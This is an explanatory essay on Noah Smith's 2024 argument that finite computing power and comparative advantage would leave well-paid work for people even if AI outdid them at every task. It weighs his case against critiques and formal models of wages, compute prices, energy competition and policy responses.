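# Noah Smith's "Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI"

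## Smith's argument that finite computing power leaves work for people

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* is an essay about what would happen to human workers if artificial intelligence outdid them at every job. Noah Smith, an economics writer, published it on his blog Noahpinion on 17 March 2024. He argued that it was possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people would still have well-paid work, much of it similar to the work of 2024. He drew on the theory of international trade to argue that because the computing power AI runs on is finite, its owners will put it to its most valuable uses and leave the remaining work to people.

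Smith writes in *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?* that he was a graduate student in economics at the University of Michigan, then an assistant professor of finance at Stony Brook University, and that he wrote a column for Bloomberg Opinion until late 2021, when he left to blog full time. He calls the blog techno-optimist, meaning that he expects new technology to matter more, and usually to do more good, than most people realise.

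In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith argues that people could keep good jobs if something limits the total amount of AI without also limiting people. Many readers thought he was promising good jobs for everyone no matter how capable AI becomes, so he added a preface to correct them when he reposted the essay in 2026.

### The belief Smith was answering

Smith lives in San Francisco and knows many people who build or fund AI. He wrote that they were certain their technology would put a lot of people out of work, and he thought he could see why. AI engineers start by asking what people would pay to have done for them, then try to get a machine to do it. Almost all of those tasks are done by people today, so engineers spend their days automating human labour and naturally extrapolate to a day when machines do all of it. Economics also seems to support their view. As machines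 take over more tasks, displaced workers crowd into the remaining ones, which pushes down pay there.

Prominent people held this belief. In his May 2026 post *AI's big messaging pivot*, Smith recalled that Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, warned in 2014 of "a new idle class" and wrote in 2021 that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero. Altman has since said that people will find new things to do. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, has kept predicting heavy job losses. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) described the heads of the leading AI companies as splitting into camps over the question.

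This squeeze has not happened so far. Nearly everyone once farmed, later many people worked in factories, and today most work in services. Yet the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. Smith attributes this to new tasks for people appearing faster than machines have taken over old ones. In 1950, for example, nobody worked in digital media marketing or as a dance therapist. The technologists reply that this time is different because AI, with some help from robotics, could learn to do everything a person can, including programming better AI. AI would then replace human workers as engines replaced horses. People's wages would fall below what they need to survive, and they would live on welfare paid by the owners of the machines.

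Smith grants that AI may one day be better than people at every conceivable task, so his argument cannot depend on human creativity, warmth or judgment. Technologists who hear his conclusion tend to assume that it relies on some human talent AI will lack, but he says outright that it does not. He does not rest his case on the historical record either.

### Marc and his secretary

Smith had raised the idea a couple of years earlier in a joint post with an OpenAI engineer who goes by roon. *Generative AI* mostly defended a milder claim, that AI takes over tasks within jobs and that its skills differ enough from human skills to make workers more productive. It also allowed that a future AI might "simply dominate at everything a human does", and that people would then have to rely on comparative advantage. The 2024 essay takes that remote case as its premise. Smith had also tried to explain the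 point on a podcast with Nathan Labenz, and decided that a blog post suited it better.

The joint post also introduced Marc, a venture capitalist (an investor in young companies) who types faster than the secretary he could hire. He hires the secretary anyway, because typing letters would take time away from deals, which earn him far more. Smith and Roon took the example from a textbook by Greg Mankiw, who got it from Paul Samuelson. Econlib's *Comparative Advantage* uses a version with the basketball player Michael Jordan as the typist.

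Marc has an *absolute advantage* over his secretary in both deals and typing, meaning that he is better at both. Smith also calls this "competitive advantage". The *opportunity cost* of using a resource in one way is the value of its best alternative use. For Marc, the opportunity cost of typing is the deals he misses. A producer has a *comparative advantage* in a task when it can do the task at a lower opportunity cost than another producer. The secretary gives up very little by typing Marc's letters, perhaps the pay from a similar job elsewhere, so the secretary has the comparative advantage in typing despite being slower at it.

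Suppose, with invented numbers, that Marc earns $1,000 an hour making deals and types twice as fast as the secretary. An hour of typing costs him $1,000 in lost earnings and saves him two hours of the secretary's pay, so he gains by hiring the secretary for less than $500 an hour.

Smith insists that everyone has a comparative advantage in something. Someone who is worse than everybody at everything, but a little less bad at drawing portraits, has one in portraits. If Marc gives up more deals per letter than the secretary does, he must give up fewer letters per deal, because each number is the reciprocal of the other. So neither of them can have the comparative advantage in both tasks. The exception is when two producers face the same tradeoff, in which case they gain nothing by dividing up the work. David Ricardo worked out the classical theory in 1817 to explain why a country that is worse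 at making everything can still trade profitably with one that is better.

Marc cannot do both jobs because his day has only so many hours. Smith calls a limit like this, which binds one producer and not the other, a *producer-specific constraint*. He thinks it protects a great many real workers. Someone in the developed world is probably worse than the reader at every job skill. That person still has a job, and more than likely a decent living, because the reader's time is also limited.

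### From Marc's hours to computing power

The essay then puts AI in Marc's place. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI becomes better than people at every task. This is the technologists' own premise, and Smith accepts it.
2. Compute, the computing power needed to run AI, is finite at any given moment. The world's stock of it grows every day, but on any one day there is only so much. Roon's way of putting this was that each use of the most advanced AI means "lighting a pile of GPUs on fire", GPUs being the chips that do the calculating.
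3. People do not run on compute. Human brains and muscles use none of it, so the shortage in step 2 limits AI alone, as the length of the day limits Marc.
4. Every use of AI therefore has an opportunity cost. Compute that goes to one job is not available for another, and its owners will direct it to the most valuable uses.
5. The tasks that lose this competition go to people, even though AI would do them better.

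The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 3. Energy could not replace compute in these steps, because people need energy too, and Smith regards competition over energy as the great danger to his scenario. In March 2024 he emailed the blogger Steve Newman, who published the exchange as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. For comparative advantage to work, Smith wrote, "you need some sort of producer-specific constraint." They agreed that with a natural limit of this kind there should be plenty of work for people. Without one, and without any policy to make up for it, a large part of the population could end up in poverty.

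Smith told Newman that if some skills remain that only people have, people will stay valuable whether or not anything limits the supply of AI. He needs the argument from scarce compute only for the extreme case in which no such skills remain, so his position is less fragile than it may look.

### One gigaflop, one doctor

Smith illustrates the argument with what he calls a toy example. Suppose one gigaflop of compute can run an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment. (The unit is a placeholder, since a gigaflop is a billion arithmetic operations, a trivial amount for a modern chip.) The AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in that hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI produces more value as a doctor, but the same gigaflop could run an AI electrical engineer and produce $2,000. Using it for the appointment therefore means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. The human doctor gives up much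 less by seeing the patient, because anything else she did with the hour would produce far less than $2,000.

Smith does not say how much her other work would bring in, so I assume $50. There are four ways to use one gigaflop and one human hour.

| The gigaflop runs | The human works as | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| an AI engineer ($2,000) | a doctor ($200) | $2,200 |
| an AI engineer ($2,000) | something else ($50) | $2,050 |
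| an AI doctor ($1,000) | a doctor ($200) | $1,200 |
| an AI doctor ($1,000) | something else ($50) | $1,050 |

If the AI does the engineering and the human doctor takes the appointment, the total is $2,200. If the AI doctor takes the patient and the human moves to the other job, the total is $1,050. The result doesn't depend on the assumed $50 for the human's work in that other job, because the first arrangement produces more for any figure below $1,200.

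Prices produce this division of labour without anyone planning it. If an engineering firm will pay up to $2,000 for the gigaflop, a clinic that wants it must match that price. The appointment is worth only $1,000, so the clinic hires the human instead.

### Whether the better use ever runs out

Given its numbers, the example shows who should do which task when there is one gigaflop, one human hour, one patient and an engineering job waiting. But Smith's conclusion depends on there always being an engineering job waiting, which the example doesn't establish.

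Adding a second gigaflop shows why. If there is also a second engineering job worth $2,000, nothing changes for the human doctor. If there is no more engineering work, the best use of the second gigaflop is the appointment. One AI does the engineering, another sees the patient, and the human moves to the $50 job, for a total of $3,050. Compute is still finite and AI is no better at medicine than before, but the human's hour is now worth $150 less.

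A reader of the blog raised a version of this objection almost at once, asking what would be left of the argument once AI became as cheap and abundant as microchips and solar panels. Smith answered in an update to the post that this confuses two kinds of cost. The resource cost of AI, in chips and electricity, can fall to any level. The opportunity cost need not fall with it, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and the extra demand raises the value of AI's best uses. He wrote that opportunity cost therefore keeps rising "without limit".

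The distinction is sound, but it does not quite complete the argument. Even if demand for AI grows enormously, the most valuable use left for the next unit of compute may still be a job that a person now holds. To prevent that, valuable new uses have to appear at least as fast as new compute does. This may well happen, but it is a forecast about the economy and does not follow from the theory of comparative advantage.

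*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) presents a small formal model of this race, comparing the stock of problems worth solving with the compute available to solve them. While the problems outnumber the compute, compute has a price, and human time keeps its value because a person who solves a problem saves some compute. If compute outgrows the problems, part of it sits idle and its price drops to zero. The effect on workers then depends on whether AI can work without a person. If every job still needs a human somewhere, for judgment or to take responsibility, there is no unemployment. If AI is fully autonomous, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their work, and under Smith's premise that group includes all of humanity.

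Garicano also asks what would keep the supply of problems ahead of the supply of compute. Entrepreneurs can create new problems at some cost *C*, the expense of turning a messy need into a clear job that an AI can attempt and someone can check. Let *z* be the expected value of an AI's work on such a job. If *C* is less than *z*, creating jobs is profitable, and firms keep doing it until compute is scarce again and rents for *z* − *C*. If *C* is as high as *z*, job creation stalls and the glut of compute persists. This supports Smith's assumption better than his own reply does, since it identifies a condition under which the better uses do not run out. How much it will cost to define and check work for AI is an open question, and data access, liability rules and payment systems would all affect the answer.

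### A richer society as the source of good pay

In steps 1 to 5, Smith argues that people would still have work. He reasons that this work would probably pay well because the customers would be rich. If AI makes the economy grow by 10% or 20% a year, a society quickly becomes very rich. He imagines output per person reaching $10 million in 2024 dollars, and expects that people that rich would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

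American output per person was roughly $85,000 in 2024. If it grew 20% a year, it would reach $10 million in about 26 years; at 10%, it would take about 50. A $300 haircut would then take the same share of average income as a $2.55 haircut did in 2024.

However, customers won't necessarily pay as much as they can afford. AI in this scenario also cuts hair better than people do. A customer with no preference for human barbers will pay one $300 only if the AI barber costs even more, so the argument from wealth also depends on the price of compute. Economists disagree about where that price would leave wages. In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute that could do the same work, and the haircut example doesn't establish how high that is. Smith says only that rising pay is possible.

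### Inequality, adjustment and ownership

Smith devotes much of the rest of the essay to what could go wrong. He writes that comparative advantage is only one force among many, and cites Paul Krugman's work on trade and economist Tyler Cowen's list of the idea's limitations. He worries most that AI could bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford to live, much as motor vehicles left horses without a place in the city. He also raises three other worries.

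One is inequality, because most people might keep their jobs and get a small pay rise while the owners of AI infrastructure become richer than anyone in history. AI could reduce the premium employers pay for human skill and greatly increase the returns to owning data centres and models. Smith does not expect doctors or hairdressers to be happy with 10% more pay if Altman and Jensen Huang, of the chipmaker Nvidia, become quadrillionaires. Output of $10 million per person is an average, so it does not rule out such inequality.

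Smith also worries about adjustment, because people and companies adapt more slowly than they do in most economic models. He points to the decline of the American Rust Belt and to the China Shock, the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports. Comparative advantage could shift quickly as AI improves. He imagines AI taking over medicine, then people taking it back ten years later because other demands on AI have raised its opportunity cost. By then, medical schools would have withered. The same reversal can happen in the example with the second gigaflop, where the human doctor loses her patient when engineering work runs short and gets the patient back when more appears. The example leaves out the years of training a doctor would need for such a switch.

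The remaining worry is that AI might come to own its means of production. The essay assumes throughout that people own the AI and receive its profits, and Smith grants that this might stop being true. He does not pursue this possibility, but it directly affects his case for good pay. Barbers can charge $300 for a haircut only if their customers share in the wealth that AI creates. If AI systems kept the profits, human barbers' customers could be as poor as the barbers.

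## Whether the remaining jobs would pay a living wage

Comparative advantage determines who should do a task but not what the task pays, and most of Smith's critics start from this gap. The theory explains why Marc leaves the typing to his secretary, but the explanation holds whether the secretary is paid well or badly.

Charles Dillon made this point about AI in an article that came up in the discussion under Tabarrok's essay *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the work people do.) Dillon observed that markets already leave about a billion people in Africa unable to afford a healthy diet, and that in rich countries the market wage of some people with cognitive disabilities is far below the legal minimum. He argued that everyone would be in that position next to a sufficiently capable AI.

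### A ceiling on the human doctor's pay

Smith's doctor example implies a maximum wage for the human doctor. In an hour, the AI doctor produces $1,000 of value and the human produces $200, so five hours of her work can replace one gigaflop. Let *p* be the price of that gigaflop. A clinic will choose the AI if five hours of her work cost more than *p*. It also won't pay her more than the $200 an hour that her work is worth. Her maximum hourly wage is therefore *p*/5 or $200, whichever is lower.

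Smith does not do this calculation, and the prices below are invented.

| Price of a gigaflop (*p*) | A fifth of *p* | Most the human can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $5 | $1 | $1 |

The table assumes that patients don't care who treats them, that the five-to-one ratio holds at every price, and that hiring a person costs the clinic nothing beyond her wage. It also assumes that she would be no closer to matching the AI in any other job. If she could do half as much gardening as the AI, she could earn up to *p*/2 as a gardener and would change jobs when *p* was low.

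She has the comparative advantage in medicine in every row, yet the most she can earn falls from $200 to $1 an hour. Whether she could live on that depends on how far other prices have fallen. If food and rent fell as far as the price of compute, she might live well. Smith's case for good pay therefore holds only if compute stays expensive relative to the things people have to buy.

### Whether compute would stay expensive

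Smith argued in his first update to the post that rising demand for AI would keep compute expensive. Readers disagreed about this in the comments on Noahpinion. One defended Smith by arguing that if an AI can either earn its owner $1,000 an hour trading stocks or save them $100 an hour as a doctor, the owner should let it trade and pay a human doctor.

Another reader answered that the owner does not have to choose, because AI is software that can be copied like an mp3 file. Copying the file is nearly free, but each running copy uses chips, and Smith's argument depends on chips being limited.

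A better reply came from a reader who accepted that running an AI costs something, say one cent an hour. At that price, people would keep adding AI stock traders, and each would earn less than the one before. A billion of them could not all make $1,000 an hour, because together they would make a trillion dollars an hour and exceed the world's annual output within a week. Once the next trader earned less than $100 an hour, owners would start running AI doctors, and they would keep adding them until the last one earned a cent an hour. A human doctor could then compete only by charging less than a cent an hour.

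Smith's argument depends on valuable new uses for compute keeping pace with its supply, while his critics' argument depends on returns to compute falling across the whole economy. Falling returns in the stock market alone wouldn't show that, since owners could move their compute to fusion research or some industry nobody has thought of yet.

Smith's argument also needs something to limit the supply of compute, because competition tends to pull its opportunity cost down towards the cost of making it. As long as a chip rents for more than it costs to build and run, firms have a reason to build another. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model a case in which a batch of tasks suddenly becomes automatable, making compute scarce and its returns very high. Investors then build more compute until it earns no more than any other machine. They allow that this adjustment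 may take a long time. High demand could support wages in the meantime, but rising demand alone would not keep the price of compute up for good.

### Overhead, and work worth very little

In his first response to Smith, an essay on his blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman objected, among other things, that human work is lower in quality and that dealing with people adds overhead. A low enough wage can make up for slow work, but not for a cost that the employer bears whatever the wage is. Suppose the clinic spends $2 an hour on scheduling the human doctor and checking her work. The most it would pay her drops from $200 to $198 in the top row of the table, and from $1 to minus $1 in the bottom row, where it would not hire her even for free. One reader objected that AI would be too busy curing diseases and designing fusion reactors for anyone to afford it as a doctor. That assumes the world will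 be in the top row, which is the point in dispute.

In March 2024, Kevin Drum wrote on his blog Jabberwocking that he expected compute to grow until a fraction of a percent of it could do every human task. He granted that comparative advantage would still hold in theory. In his example, if aliens invaded, people would farm by hand to free every robot for defence. Without such an emergency, he doubted that anyone would keep working so that the last 0.01% of compute could go to something slightly better, and he thought no society would vote for that.

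People work because they need the income, though, and rarely to raise national output. They could stop only if someone else supported them, so Drum's political prediction depends on generous redistribution. His 0.01% figure is a stronger objection to Smith's case when applied to pay. If 0.01% of compute could replace all human work, then that work is worth about 0.01% of what compute produces. Smith imagines output of $10 million per person, and 0.01% of that is $1,000 a year. At 1% it would be $100,000, so a very rich society could have either level of pay.

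### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett, then writing for the research group Epoch AI, guessed in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that human wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He accepts comparative advantage but says it is compatible with wages at any level, including one too low to buy enough calories.

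Barnett relies on an old idea, that workers produce more when they have more capital (machines, buildings and roads) to work with, so adding workers without adding capital lowers what each additional worker contributes. AGI would in effect add an enormous number of workers. In a standard textbook model, wages rise with the cube root of capital per worker, so a thousandfold increase in the workforce with the same capital would cut wages to a tenth. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would not change. Barnett thinks capital could lag, because the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job.

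He also thinks AI could speed up construction and invention enough to keep wages rising for many years. His pessimism is mostly about the long run, because technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10 to the power of 129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, scarce natural resources would begin to pull wages down. Without AGI, wages would stop falling at subsistence, since workers who can't afford food die and the survivors' labour becomes scarcer. With AGI, wages could fall as low as the cost of running the machines, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

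The probabilities are Barnett's guesses, not outputs of the model, and they cover only wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, because people also have other sources of income, such as investments. In that case, most people would prosper without the plentiful, high-paying jobs Smith describes.

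In his essay, Tabarrok defends an outcome closer to Smith's. Workers have received 50% to 60% of national income for at least 200 years, even as machines took over almost everything people did in 1800. He argues that automation gave each worker more capital to work with and raised incomes, which increased demand for other goods. He also points out that less skilled workers have already lived through something like the arrival of AGI. Population growth and better transport brought many millions of more capable people into their labour market, and the less skilled workers' pay still rose.

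These are good reasons to doubt that each automated task leaves workers poorer. But the more capable newcomers in his example took two decades to raise and could work only so many hours a day. They also needed food and housing, which kept the price of their time well above what a less skilled worker needed to live on. Compute might not stay that expensive. In a follow-up that a reader quotes under the essay, Tabarrok says that higher wages are not guaranteed and bases his optimism partly on people and AI being far from perfect substitutes, which may not be true in Smith's extreme case.

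### Wages when machines take over the last task

In his second update, Smith recommended Korinek and Suh's paper as a formal treatment of some of these ideas. Korinek and Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much compute a machine would need. Machines can do every task below a certain line, and one unit of capital does exactly as much of that work as one unit of labour. Only people can do the tasks above the line, which rises over time. Output needs some of every task, so a shortage of any one limits how much the others can contribute.

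While machines are plentiful and human-only tasks are numerous, people are the scarce ingredient and earn more than capital does. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and *K*/*L* the amount of capital per unit of labour. People keep their premium as long as

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ).

Past that point, there are too many workers for all of them to do human-only tasks at the higher wage. Some move into automated tasks, where each is worth as much as a unit of capital, and everyone's wage falls to the return on capital. With ten units of capital per unit of labour, this happens when machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks. In one such example, where tasks are strong complements, wages start to fall once about 83% of tasks are automated and then drop by around 85%.

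Smith summarised the paper as predicting a sudden fall at the very end, when machines take over the last task. In the paper, that result applies to an upper bound on wages, calculated as if the capital stock could adjust instantly. In the two simulations that reach AGI, wages collapse before automation is complete. When full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly before collapsing. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three.

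He also wrote that the good outcomes are those in which a few tasks remain that only people can do. Good outcomes require more than a few such tasks, and capital must accumulate fast enough to keep workers scarce. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages collapse if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, even though some human tasks always remain. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which gives an overview of the model, also notes that wages may decline even without full automation. But in a scenario where a burst of automation leaves a long tail of human tasks, wages collapse and then start growing again around the ninth year, once capital has caught up.

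Smith was right that labour and capital end up with equal returns and that wages do not fall to zero. He attributed this to comparative advantage, but in the model people and machines are equally good at every automated task, so neither has a comparative advantage in those tasks. Wages stay above zero because a person is still worth as much as a unit of capital. They end at the level they would have in the model without automation, so workers lose everything machines had added to their pay.

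### Wages at the cost of the compute that replaces a worker

The model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* is closer to Smith's reasoning. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading it as a formal version of the opportunity-cost argument. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do every task with a finite amount of compute, and that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

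He values people's work by the compute it saves. An hour of the human doctor's work replaces a fifth of a gigaflop, so a clinic that hires her frees that much compute for something else. The clinic would use the AI if she asked for more than *p*/5, and another employer could profit by offering her a little more if she earned less. Her wage therefore settles at *p*/5, the maximum shown in the table. Workers who can do several tasks choose the one that saves the most compute. Some inessential work may never be automated, but it pays less than the compute needed to do it would cost, since otherwise firms would automate it.

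All of this would matter little if *p* fell to almost nothing. In Restrepo's model it does not, because the economy spreads new compute over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, growing food and moving goods. No single use becomes glutted, so another unit of compute always adds something to output. This answers the objection about the billionth stock trader better than Smith did, but it supports a weaker claim. Smith said the value of compute would rise without limit, but in the model, when compute limits automation, its value falls during the transition and then levels off. It can keep rising in an extension where AI also does scientific research, and by Restrepo's equations wages in production would then rise too, though more slowly than output.

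Restrepo also shows that total wages can be higher after AGI than before it. Suppose a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and made things the old way. They would produce as much there as a similar group did before AI. The rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they could produce more in the zone than they earned outside it, moving them would raise total output, and in an efficient economy they would already have moved. Their wages outside must therefore be at least as high as the old ones. If this holds, the average wage in a world of $10 million per person could not be the $1,000 a year implied by Drum's figure, because people would earn more by working for one another.

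The comparison is with an economy that has no compute, so the result does not imply that wages will exceed their 2024 level. It applies to workers as a whole, so some groups could still lose. It also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs.

Labour's share of income still goes to zero, because pay depends on the compute a worker replaces, which stays fixed while total compute keeps growing. Restrepo values each person at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^25 to 10^28 for eight billion people. He puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 and cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10^54. On those figures, people would supply nearly all of the combined total at first but almost none of it in the end. A worker's pay could hold steady while nearly all the gains from growth went to the owners of compute.

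### Why one model has a collapse and the other can have a rise

The two results are closer than they look. If every task took the same amount of compute and workers could do any of them, Restrepo's economy would behave like Korinek and Suh's after full automation, and wages would equal those in an economy without machines. But Restrepo lets the amount of compute vary between tasks, so people can specialise in the tasks where they save the most compute, and that can raise total wages above that level. This specialisation is the part of his model that most resembles comparative advantage.

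The rest of the difference comes from what sets the pace of automation. Korinek and Suh assume that machines take over tasks on a fixed schedule, whether or not there is enough capital to keep workers scarce. Restrepo considers a similar case, in which the pace depends on better algorithms, and there too wages drop when machines learn the last task a group of workers can do. If a shortage of compute limits the pace instead, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. Smith's expectation of good pay fits the compute-limited case much better.

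Two later papers dispute Restrepo's conclusion that labour's share of income must vanish. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical work may need so much compute to automate that people keep doing it, and earning a share of income from it, for a long time. The paper claims to relax an assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but Restrepo already lets the costs differ. People would keep such work indefinitely only if some of it were impossible to automate or compute stopped growing, and either would contradict his premises. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck will be the cost of having people verify what AI has done. That would keep people valuable, but only because they would have a necessary role that AI cannot fill, and Smith's argument was meant to hold without one.

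Both models are less favorable to workers when production needs an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Korinek and Suh find that with such an input, and as automation approaches completeness, wages always end up equal to the return on capital, even if some human tasks remain at every stage. Restrepo's zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for the fixed input, and his guarantee about total wages would no longer hold.

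## Whether AI would outbid people for energy and land

Smith's greatest worry is that AI would outbid people for energy. If making more compute requires only more energy, people might be unable to afford fuel, electricity, manufactured goods or even food. Smith wrote that it could then "make economic sense to starve human beings" to produce more AI.

### What a shortage of energy would do to prices and pay

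Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI chip draws one kilowatt, including its cooling, and does work worth $2 an hour. Its owner would pay up to $2 for a kilowatt-hour rather than switch it off, while American households paid roughly 17 cents in 2025. But if factories can make only a million of these chips, together they draw one gigawatt, however much their owners could afford. As long as power companies can supply that gigawatt on top of everyone else's needs, competition keeps the price of electricity near the cost of generating it, and the chips' owners keep the rest of the $2.

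Now suppose factories can make any number of chips for almost nothing. Owners plug in more chips until electricity runs short, then bid against each other and against households for it. The price of a kilowatt-hour rises to the value of the work that the last chip added can do with it. That would be less than $2, because the most valuable uses get electricity first, but it could still be far more than households can pay. Most of the value of compute would then go to power plant owners.

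The effect on the human doctor's pay is less obvious, because expensive energy also makes her AI rival more expensive. She can earn at most a fifth of the price of the gigaflop that would replace her. If energy is the gigaflop's only cost, and running it for an hour takes *E* kilowatt-hours, then an hour's pay buys her at most *E*/5 kilowatt-hours, whatever the price of electricity. An adult eats about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of food a day. Even if food cost no more than the same amount of energy bought as electricity, *E* would have to be at least about 1.6 for eight hours' work to buy a day's calories, and she also needs heating and a home. Her living standard therefore depends on how much energy an AI needs to do her job, and more efficient chips lower the most she can earn, measured in energy.

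### Why the horses disappeared

Smith's main example is the horse. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still collapsed once motor vehicles arrived. The calories they ate became cheaper, but they also needed urban land for stables and a great deal of human time and care. Smith writes that both had become more profitable to use elsewhere, so people sent their horses to slaughter.

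An owner gives up a horse when it earns less than it costs to keep. Smith stresses the cost, whereas Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, stresses the earnings. Engines were about a hundred times better at every job horses did, so horses had nothing to specialise in. Engines also made food and transport so cheap that a horse's work no longer paid for its upkeep.

Tabarrok expects people to fare better, partly because AI's lead over them will vary from task to task. An AI that can replace a thousand software engineers might be only twice as good as a human economist, so people could specialise in work like economics. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology. And people own the AI, so they will decide how to spend what it earns, and may spend much of it on things other people make. He admits that specialising raises what people produce but not necessarily what they are paid,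 because the price of their products could fall faster than their output rises. He would also worry about fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence, which could replace many workers without making society much richer.

Most of this is about earnings. Tabarrok mentions land only in passing and does not discuss energy. He points out that workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes, but those workers all need roughly the same food and housing. An AI owner who can use energy to produce more AI has a reason to bid for energy that people need, whereas a lawyer has no similar way to use a secretary's food to produce more lawyers.

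His point about ownership is the one that addresses Smith's worry. Horses owned nothing, so rising stable prices could only hurt them. A person who owns part of a power company earns more as energy gets more expensive and can keep buying it, but someone who owns nothing but their labour doesn't have that protection.

Smith also gives two cases in which he says market forces hurt people by sending local resources to rich people far away. In the first, agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. For the second, he cites the view that cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

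The Indian case fits Smith's fear well, since land that could have grown food for local people grew crops for richer buyers. The Colorado River fits it less well, because water law in the American West generally favours whoever claimed the water first. Many farms hold very old claims, so they did not need to outbid the cities. If anything, the Colorado is evidence that law can keep a scarce resource with users who would otherwise be outbid.

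### Governments and the cost of chip factories

Smith expects most governments to act before people starve, by limiting AI's use of resources or taxing its owners. He can imagine a few owners overthrowing governments with armies of robots, but thinks it unlikely. He also thinks governments may not have to act, because turning energy into compute is so hard and expensive. As evidence he cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not changed much over time, so something other than energy must be making the factories more expensive, and households do not compete for it.

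Rock's Law describes the cost of a factory, though, and compute can still get cheaper if each factory's output grows faster than its cost. Over 20 years, five doublings make a factory 32 times as expensive. If the computing power of the chips a factory makes each year doubled every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time, and the factory cost per unit of compute would fall to about one thirty-second. Smith is right that making a chip takes much more than electricity, which is a good reason to expect the bottleneck to last for some years. But much of what a factory needs is expert work to design it, build it and make its machines. In the world Smith imagines, AI does all of that better than people, so the bottleneck he relies on could be weakest there.

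### Newman's question

In an email to Smith on 24 March 2024, Steve Newman asked him to imagine a ruler of the whole planet who cares only about material output. Newman asked why that ruler would keep people alive instead of putting everything into more chip factories, which would soon produce more than it took to build them. A farm robot could clear land for a factory. Farmland could hold solar panels, the materials that maintain houses could go into more robots, and the electricity that lights people's homes could power the construction.

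Newman granted that compute is limited at any given moment, but said the ruler could invest in raising the limit over time. Newman was asking about the opportunity cost of feeding the doctor, whereas Smith's post had counted the opportunity cost of the AI's time.

Smith replied the same day. He compared the situation to a textbook case in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves. Economists call even that outcome Pareto optimal, because nobody else can gain unless the owner loses something. Smith wrote that a limit on how much compute anyone can build would prevent such an outcome. On whether investment would remove that limit in the long run, he answered, "I don't know; that depends on technological considerations." He also agreed that Rock's Law would not stop the world from building factories.

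This is a large concession. Smith had written in the post that it "doesn't matter how much compute we get, or how fast we build" it, because the amount would always be finite. His answer to Newman implies that a finite amount of compute protects people only while something prevents AI's owners from turning people's energy and land into more compute.

Smith wrote that to protect human jobs, a government would need only "one simple super-regulation", a limit on the energy that goes to data centres. Alternatively, it could nationalise natural resources and share the income through something like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Smith thought this would be easier than collectivising ownership of AI and would have the same result in the long run.

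A limit on data centres' electricity would leave more for households and make compute scarcer, which would also support wages. That support would gradually weaken as more efficient chips got more compute from the same electricity. A resource fund would instead let AI grow and pay people from the proceeds. It would pay most when energy is the bottleneck, the situation Smith fears most, because the owners of energy would then collect most of the value of compute. If chips stayed scarce, that money would go to the owners of chips, and the fund would be a poor substitute for a stake in AI.

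On 25 March, Newman sent a four-point summary of what he thought they agreed on. He wrote that a natural limit on AI would leave people plenty of work, and so would an artificial limit, such as one on data centres' energy. Governments could instead share out wealth, for instance by nationalising natural resources, and people might then not find conventional jobs but would not need them. If none of this happened, many people could become destitute, although Newman thought this should be quite avoidable.

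Smith accepted the summary on 28 March, with his proviso about skills that only people have. Newman had told him that he did not expect any serious natural limit in practice. If Newman is right, good jobs in Smith's extreme case depend on legislation.

### From a caveat to a case for limits

When Smith reposted the essay, he put this condition in a new preface. Personal Learnings' *Noahpinion*, a reader's index of the blog, dates the repost to 28 March 2026, two years after he accepted Newman's summary. Smith names two limits that could apply only to AI: a shortage of compute, and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use. He says both amount to some sort of restriction on data centres, and that readers can take the post as advocating one, though "perhaps not the hard cap that Bernie Sanders is advocating".

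In the 2024 text Smith went less far, predicting only that governments would probably limit AI if lives were at stake and leaving open whether they would need to. A shortage of chips would protect people without anyone having to decide anything, while a government restriction has to pass a legislature and then survive lobbying by some of the richest companies in the world.

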